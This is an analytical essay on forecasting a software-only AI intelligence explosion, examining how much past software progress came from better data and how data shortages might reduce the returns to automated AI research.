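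Forecasters estimate the size of a software-only explosion largely from r, the returns to software research, which they infer from past software progress. If much of that progress came from data that people wrote or experts sold, it is a poor guide to what AI systems doing research alone in a datacentre could achieve.

### How much software progress came from better data

In his Epoch AI piece on software progress, Ho's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls tenfold a year, but he finds it hard to explain that rate by better algorithms alone. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so at that rate its methods should need about a millionth of the compute to reach the same ability. Yet both models are Transformers, and the differences between their designs hardly seem large enough to explain that. Ho thinks that better data explains much of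 the gain, and that some algorithms save more compute in larger training runs.

On the role of data, he relies mainly on the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that most "algorithmic progress" is really data progress. Developers trained early language models on barely filtered web pages. They now filter the pages more, add AI-written examples of the tasks they care about, and pay experts for more examples. Millidge cites Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. He argues from experience rather than detailed measurements, and suggests testing the claim by training a 2022 design and a 2025 design with the same compute, each on 2022 data and on 2025 data, to see whether the newer design or the newer data helps more.

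AI-written data can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one), kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute, although that figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Ho also points out that distillation reproduces an existing model's abilities with less compute but doesn't produce greater ones. During an explosion, it would give a company more AI researchers, but not better ones. He is not sure that better data can explain the whole gain, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

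The best evidence on algorithms comes from small experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network language researchers used before it. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Ho notes that a simple extrapolation to 10^23 gives a factor of more than 20,000. Measured progress would therefore have continued for years after the Transformer's invention even if nobody had improved it, because companies kept training larger models. However, the extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, none of which used more than 10^18 calculations.

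Based on other studies, Gundlach and colleagues put the contribution of better data at threefold or less, but they considered the estimate too uncertain to include in their total. This doesn't necessarily contradict Millidge, because Gundlach's group measured error at predicting text, whereas companies buy expert data to make models better at tasks. A model that has studied thousands of worked proofs may be much better at mathematics but hardly better at predicting an ordinary web page.

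In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes examines how much cheaper it has become to match GPT-2 on tasks. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy, matched its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about a 600th of the cost. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better learning algorithms by 5, engineering optimisations by 2.5 and better data by 8.

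Excluding hardware, the gain from software is a hundredfold. Because the factors multiply, we have to measure their shares in doublings. A hundredfold gain is 6.6 doublings and the eightfold gain from data is three, so data accounts for about 45% of the software gain. Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models, and other breakdowns would also fit the total. His estimate also concerns a very small model, for which large-scale effects hardly matter. Still, about half is a reasonable working figure, and nobody has published a measurement good enough to replace it.

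This share is hard to interpret because of how nanochat's data was made. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, built the dataset by having a Llama 3 model rate nearly half a million web pages for educational value, then training a small classifier to rate the rest the same way. An AI did the sorting, so automated researchers could do this kind of work. But people wrote the pages, and sorting them again adds little once a developer has picked out the best ones.

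### Estimates of r and how data changes them

Epoch has estimated r in several fields with usable records. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) lists Epoch's central estimates: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of mathematical optimisation), 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

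These estimates miss some improvements made after pretraining and many new abilities, so Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software as a whole was about 1 to 4. They lowered it to about 0.5 to 2 if the stock of chips stays fixed. Davidson had earlier made a similar calculation in an online discussion, starting from a figure for image recognition and correcting it step by step.

| Consideration | r after the correction |
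|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer pick the easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns diminish more steeply by the time AI automates research | 1.2 |

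He gave a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Most of the corrections are rough judgements, and two of them double or nearly halve the result. None of them lowers the result to account for data needs.

A deduction for data is simple to calculate. Let d be the share of past software progress, counted in doublings, that came from better data. Let m be the fraction of that data progress that automated researchers could keep up by themselves. Then

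corrected r = r × (1 − d + d × m)

If r is 1.6, d is one half and m is zero, the corrected r is 0.8. Each doubling of efficiency would then take 19% longer than the one before, rather than the 23% less time implied by the uncorrected r. The table assumes throughout that half of past progress came from data.

| r before the correction | Corrected r if AI can make none of the data progress | If it can make half | Fraction it must make to keep r above 1 |
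|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | two thirds |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | one quarter |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | any at all |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | none |

If m is zero, Eth and Davidson's range for r of 0.5 to 2 becomes 0.25 to 1, and no value in that range would produce an explosion. An estimate of r is therefore hard to use without an estimate of m, and nobody has measured m.

Published estimates of r have errors in both directions. Most measure research effort by counting researchers or their papers, which leaves out the billions of dollars that companies spend on outside data. This makes r too high, because some of the improvement attributed to researchers came from data the companies bought. The estimates for language models, however, are based on software improving about threefold a year. Ho thinks the true rate is nearer tenfold and writes that this should raise r several-fold. If the growth in research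 effort is unchanged, the definition of r implies an increase by a factor of about 2.1, because tenfold is 3.3 doublings and threefold is 1.6.

A correction for compute could be as large as the one for data. Based on OpenAI's spending, Ho and Whitfill estimated that compute accounts for about two thirds of the growth in research output at the margin. In the simplest model where compute and labor can partly replace each other, holding compute fixed cuts r to a third of its value, which put all their estimates below 1. Simply multiplying this correction by the one for data could count the same loss twice. For example, if a training method works only in large runs on better data, both corrections would deduct the gain from that method.

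### Whether making better data is itself research

The lowest figures assume that automated researchers could make no progress on data, which is very unlikely. Improving data is already a large part of what AI researchers do. They write filters, choose mixtures of sources, build reinforcement-learning environments and check whether each change helps. Ho thinks better environments alone might drive an explosion. His main reason for doubting an explosion is that the best algorithms depend on larger training runs, but he says this may apply less to gains from data.

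The research loop also doesn't need all the data that companies now buy. Benchmarks of general ability include medicine, law and science, so data from doctors and lawyers raises measured software progress. An AI system designing a training algorithm can do without most of that data. If the supply stopped, companies' models would improve less in medicine, but the loop could continue. Part of the 45% in Byrnes's breakdown may therefore broaden the range of subjects models can handle while hardly improving their ability to do AI research.

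The loop also does not need ever more data. In his Forethought essay, Davidson points out that software progress usually reduces both the data and the compute needed for a given ability. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the number of tokens, so a company with a fixed stock of chips could use ten times as many tokens only by making the model much smaller or training for much longer. Davidson expects companies to use less compute per training run during a fast explosion, so that each new generation arrives sooner.

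He allows for one increase in quantity. In reinforcement learning, a model may take hundreds or thousands of steps before it gets a single score. If graders scored the steps as well, the model would learn more from each task. This improvement couldn't sustain an explosion, because a company could make it only once.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Ho and others that most algorithmic progress let developers get more from the same amount of data, and take this as a reason to think data will not become a bottleneck. Ho suggests the finding may instead reflect improvements in the data itself, and calls it weak evidence because small changes to the calculation could reverse it. An isolated company could still use better algorithms, but if the gains depend on better data, it would lack the outside experts needed to write that data.

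The value of m therefore depends on the kind of data. Automated researchers could probably match people at generating programming tasks, because they can check the tasks by running the programs. They would find it harder to produce good examples of research judgement, because checking one may require a training run that takes weeks. AI companies have their own researchers' records and could add to them before an explosion began, so m could be well above zero even for judgement. At an initial r of 1.6, m would only have to exceed a quarter.

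### Davidson's two slowdowns

Davidson agrees that forecasts of an explosion, including his own, are too aggressive if data becomes harder to improve. He expects one slowdown from a loss of data coverage and another from the difficulty of improving data quality.

As automated researchers made discoveries, their training data would cover less of what they needed to know. When AI first matches people at AI research, it will have learned today's methods from millions of human explanations and billions of lines of code. It will probably still need far more material than a person to learn something new. If it then invented a replacement for the Transformer, there would be no textbooks, tutorials or old programming projects about the new design, so the next generation of AI might be worse at using it than at using the Transformer.

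Current models learned about Transformers by reading about them in many contexts, including mistakes and their corrections. A single paper by the inventors of a new design would not provide that variety. A company could have AI systems write similarly varied material about the design, or practise with it in thousands of experiments, but either would take compute. Davidson calls this extra compute the "paradigm tax". A company might avoid the tax by rejecting a new design that its AI systems understood poorly, but it would lose whatever the design could have contributed.

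The slowdown caused by data needs would end once AI could learn a new idea from as little data as a person does. Davidson doesn't expect this until late in the explosion, so most of the slowdown would come early.

The second slowdown would begin when training data became better than the best human work. Until now, developers have mostly improved data by finding or buying good examples that people could already produce. They filtered out poor web pages, then moved from general crowdworkers to qualified experts. No human examples exist above the level of the best experts, so an AI system might have to think about a problem for a very long time, record the best solution it found, and train its successor to reach solutions of that quality quickly. This method, known as iterated distillation and amplification, uses scarce compute to make data that companies once got from people.

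Davidson thinks it would work, because it is often easier to set a difficult problem and check the answer than to solve the problem. Human experts already build tasks they could not complete themselves. A model that succeeds at such a task produces a better example than any person could have given it.

He also gives a reason to think the effect is small. In some fields, developers already use data close to the best human standard, and software progress there may not have slowed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies were also spending much more on data, which could have kept progress steady even as experts became more expensive and each improvement became harder to get. During an explosion, bigger budgets for human experts would help little once AI had overtaken them.

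### Whether the slowdowns would stop the acceleration

Davidson expects both slowdowns to reduce the pace of progress but not to stop it from accelerating. He gives an example in which AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If a shortage of data made everything take 50% longer, the first stage would take six months and the second six weeks, so the second would still be four times as fast.

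When r is 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 0.89 times as long as the last. If the need for data makes every doubling take 1.5 times as long, that ratio stays at 0.89 and progress still accelerates. But if data gets harder to make with each doubling, the slowdown factor grows, and the ratio is higher by the same percentage. If the factor grows by 5% per doubling, the ratio is 0.94 and progress still accelerates. At about 12%, the ratio reaches 1, and above that each doubling takes longer than the one before.

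The handicap can grow by a factor of up to 2^(1 − 1/r) per doubling before the acceleration ends, which is growth of 6.5% if r is 1.1, 30% if r is 1.6 and 41% if r is 2. The table shows the effect on total time when r is 1.2 and the first doubling would take a month without a handicap.

| Handicap from data | Months to a 1,000-fold gain | Months to a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 8.3 |
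| Constant at 50% | 9.4 | 12.4 |
| Starts at zero and grows 5% per doubling | 7.5 | 11.4 |
| Starts at zero and grows 12% per doubling | 10 | 20 |
| Starts at zero and grows 20% per doubling | 14 | 41 |

A growing handicap would only moderately delay a thousandfold gain. Even if the handicap grew by 20% per doubling, the company would reach that gain in a little over a year. The same growth would lengthen the time to a millionfold gain from eight months to more than three years.

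Davidson argues that the handicap is "the same at every stage" because humans have written nothing about each new method, and there are no human examples of work better than the best human work. But the automated researchers would lose the useful human writing gradually. The first new method might resemble the Transformer closely enough for most of the old material to help, while a method built on five earlier AI inventions would resemble it much less. The handicap would therefore grow until hardly any of the old material was still relevant.

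A handicap of this kind could interrupt the acceleration even if its final size were modest. Suppose r is 1.2 and the handicap eventually makes each doubling take twice as long as it otherwise would. If the handicap reaches that size over six doublings, it grows by about 12% per doubling, which is just enough to hold progress at a steady pace. If it reaches that size over three, progress slows during those doublings and then accelerates again. If it takes ten, progress accelerates throughout.

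The difficulty of producing good enough data could grow for longer, because it has no such natural end. Each generation of AI would need better examples than the last could easily produce, and producing them might take more and more reasoning. Software progress would reduce the compute needed for each step of that reasoning. The handicap would stay constant if compute per step fell as fast as the number of steps rose, and would grow if it fell more slowly.

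Suppose that making data takes 20% of a company's compute, and that this share is multiplied by 1.3 with each doubling, rising to 26%, 34% and 44%. The compute left for everything else would fall from 80% to 74%, 66% and 56%. If the pace of research were proportional to the remaining compute, the same research would take 8% longer after the first doubling, a further 12% longer after the second and a further 18% longer after the third. An explosion with r = 1.2 would start to slow after the second doubling.

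Davidson also considers a model in which an explosion would be faster than forecasters expect. In this model, data has been getting steadily harder to improve as it approaches the best human standard, so past measurements of r already include this growing difficulty. If the difficulty stopped growing once AI passed that standard, r would rise. He thinks this is less likely than a single slowdown, because copying an expert's work and creating something better are quite different tasks.

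A constant or temporary handicap is more plausible for new methods, because AI systems would also be getting better at learning. A growing handicap is a more serious possibility for data quality, especially in work that takes a large training run to check. Its effect would depend on how far r was above 1. An explosion with r at 2 could continue despite a handicap that grew by a third with every doubling, but an explosion with r at 1.1 could fail because of a change too small for anyone to have measured.

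### Published estimates of size and speed

Davidson would be surprised if the two slowdowns more than doubled the time an explosion takes. He doesn't derive this figure from a model, and it assumes that other limits, such as compute, have not already prevented the explosion. A delay of that size could still determine whether a particular forecast comes true. With r at 1.2 and a first doubling of one month, a 100,000-fold gain would take about 8 months without the slowdowns and about 16 months if they made every doubling take twice as long.

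A gain of that size within a year is one of the few outcomes that people on different sides have put probabilities on. Ho gives it about a 15% chance if AI automates AI research. In 2025, Davidson gave a 10–40% chance of a gain at least that large in effective training compute, a range that includes Ho's figure. Ho leans against an explosion and Davidson has spent years arguing that one is plausible, but their estimates are closer than those positions suggest.

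How extraordinary a 100,000-fold gain would be depends on the current pace of software progress. At tenfold a year, it would take five years. It would take about 17 years at twofold a year and about three at fiftyfold, the ends of Ho's 80% interval.

Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the total size of a software-only explosion in another Forethought paper in 2025. They thought an explosion was about 60% likely to compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% likely to compress more than ten years into that time. A normal year of progress includes gains from both software and additional compute, so software alone would have to match both. Their model allows returns to fall as software approaches its limits, but it does not treat data as a separate input, so the slowdowns that Davidson described in 2026 would lower these estimates somewhat.

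Falling returns could end the acceleration early even with unlimited data. In his step-by-step calculation, Davidson assumed that software was about ten orders of magnitude from its physical limits and that r would fall by about 0.17 with each tenfold gain. Starting from 1.2, r would reach 1 after a gain of about 15-fold. Progress would peak at that point and then slow gradually, so much of the total gain would come after the acceleration ended.

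That makes the starting pace very important. When AI first matches people at AI research, Davidson expects AI systems and people together to do perhaps ten times as much thinking as people alone. If thinking accounts for about half of research progress and compute for the rest, software progress would become about three times as fast. Overall AI progress would only double in speed, because it also depends on additional chips. Eth and Davidson had suggested a larger speedup, with efficiency doubling every month or two instead of every six months. Either pace would be very fast even if r were below 1.

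### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried in September 2026 to estimate how close AI is to accelerating by itself. In their model, better algorithms affect further research in two ways. They make the next algorithm easier or harder to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps it do research. Progress in algorithms accelerates with no growth in outside inputs if

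a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage change in the rate of new improvements when algorithms get 1% better but AI's abilities stay the same. A 1% improvement in algorithms raises AI's abilities by c%, and a 1% rise in those abilities speeds up research by b%.

In this model, a shortage of data lowers c. Suppose a is 0.4, b is 1 and c is 0.8. The total is 1.2, so progress accelerates. If the company runs short of good data and c falls to 0.5, the total is 0.9 and the acceleration ends, even though the researchers are as good at finding algorithms as before. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a case in which algorithms keep improving at an accelerating rate but AI's abilities do not, because each improvement adds less ability than the last.

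Cunningham and colleagues' calibration suggests that the loop does not yet sustain itself. For it to do so, each point that a new model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research 15% more productive, but they estimate that each point adds only 9%. A model that scores four points higher than the last one would then make research about 41% more productive, when the loop would need about 75%. The 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which may be wrong, and the evidence suggests that the true figure is rising.

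Much better evidence exists inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The spending breakdown would help show how much past progress depended on outside data. Companies could also try to improve a model for several months using only AI-generated data, and compare the gain with that of a team that could still hire experts. This would directly measure m for today's models.

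### What a deep but narrow explosion would look like

If an AI company improved its software a thousandfold within a year, using only data from inside its datacentre, it could run about a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same chips, or fewer and much better ones. Some projects that had taken a human team months would take them hours, as long as the experiments were small. But the company's models might know little more about nursing or running a warehouse than they did at the start.

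Even a narrow explosion would affect more than AI research. Davidson expects companies to train AI systems that do research on related work, such as mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and on general skills, such as using a computer and finishing long projects. The resulting systems might write most kinds of software and find security flaws faster than people could fix them. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish the narrow abilities that sustain the feedback loop from the broad ones on which most economic effects depend.

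Customers would notice lower prices first. If an AI system could already handle a company's routine correspondence, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would make the computing almost free. Firms would then use the system for work where it had been too expensive, even if it had learned nothing new about their business. But a hospital that had rejected an AI system because of its mistakes would have little reason to adopt a cheaper version that made the same mistakes.

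Outsiders might underestimate the explosion. Employment, drug approvals and factory output could look much as they had the year before. AI scores in mathematics and programming would rise quickly, while those in robotics and unfamiliar office work would rise slowly. Governments that tracked only the size of training runs could also miss the explosion. Eth and Davidson warn that fast software progress would make compute-based rules out of date. After a thousandfold gain, a developer could use 10^23 calculations to train a model that once would have taken 10^26, and stay well below a legal threshold of 10^25.

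How long the explosion stayed narrow would depend partly on how far it went. If it went far, it might produce an AI that could learn other jobs from a few months of records. If the loop instead faded after a thirtyfold gain, the company might have much cheaper models that still learned roughly as slowly as today's. It would then need to collect data on something like the scale Reed expects, with perhaps a few times as many AI systems to help.
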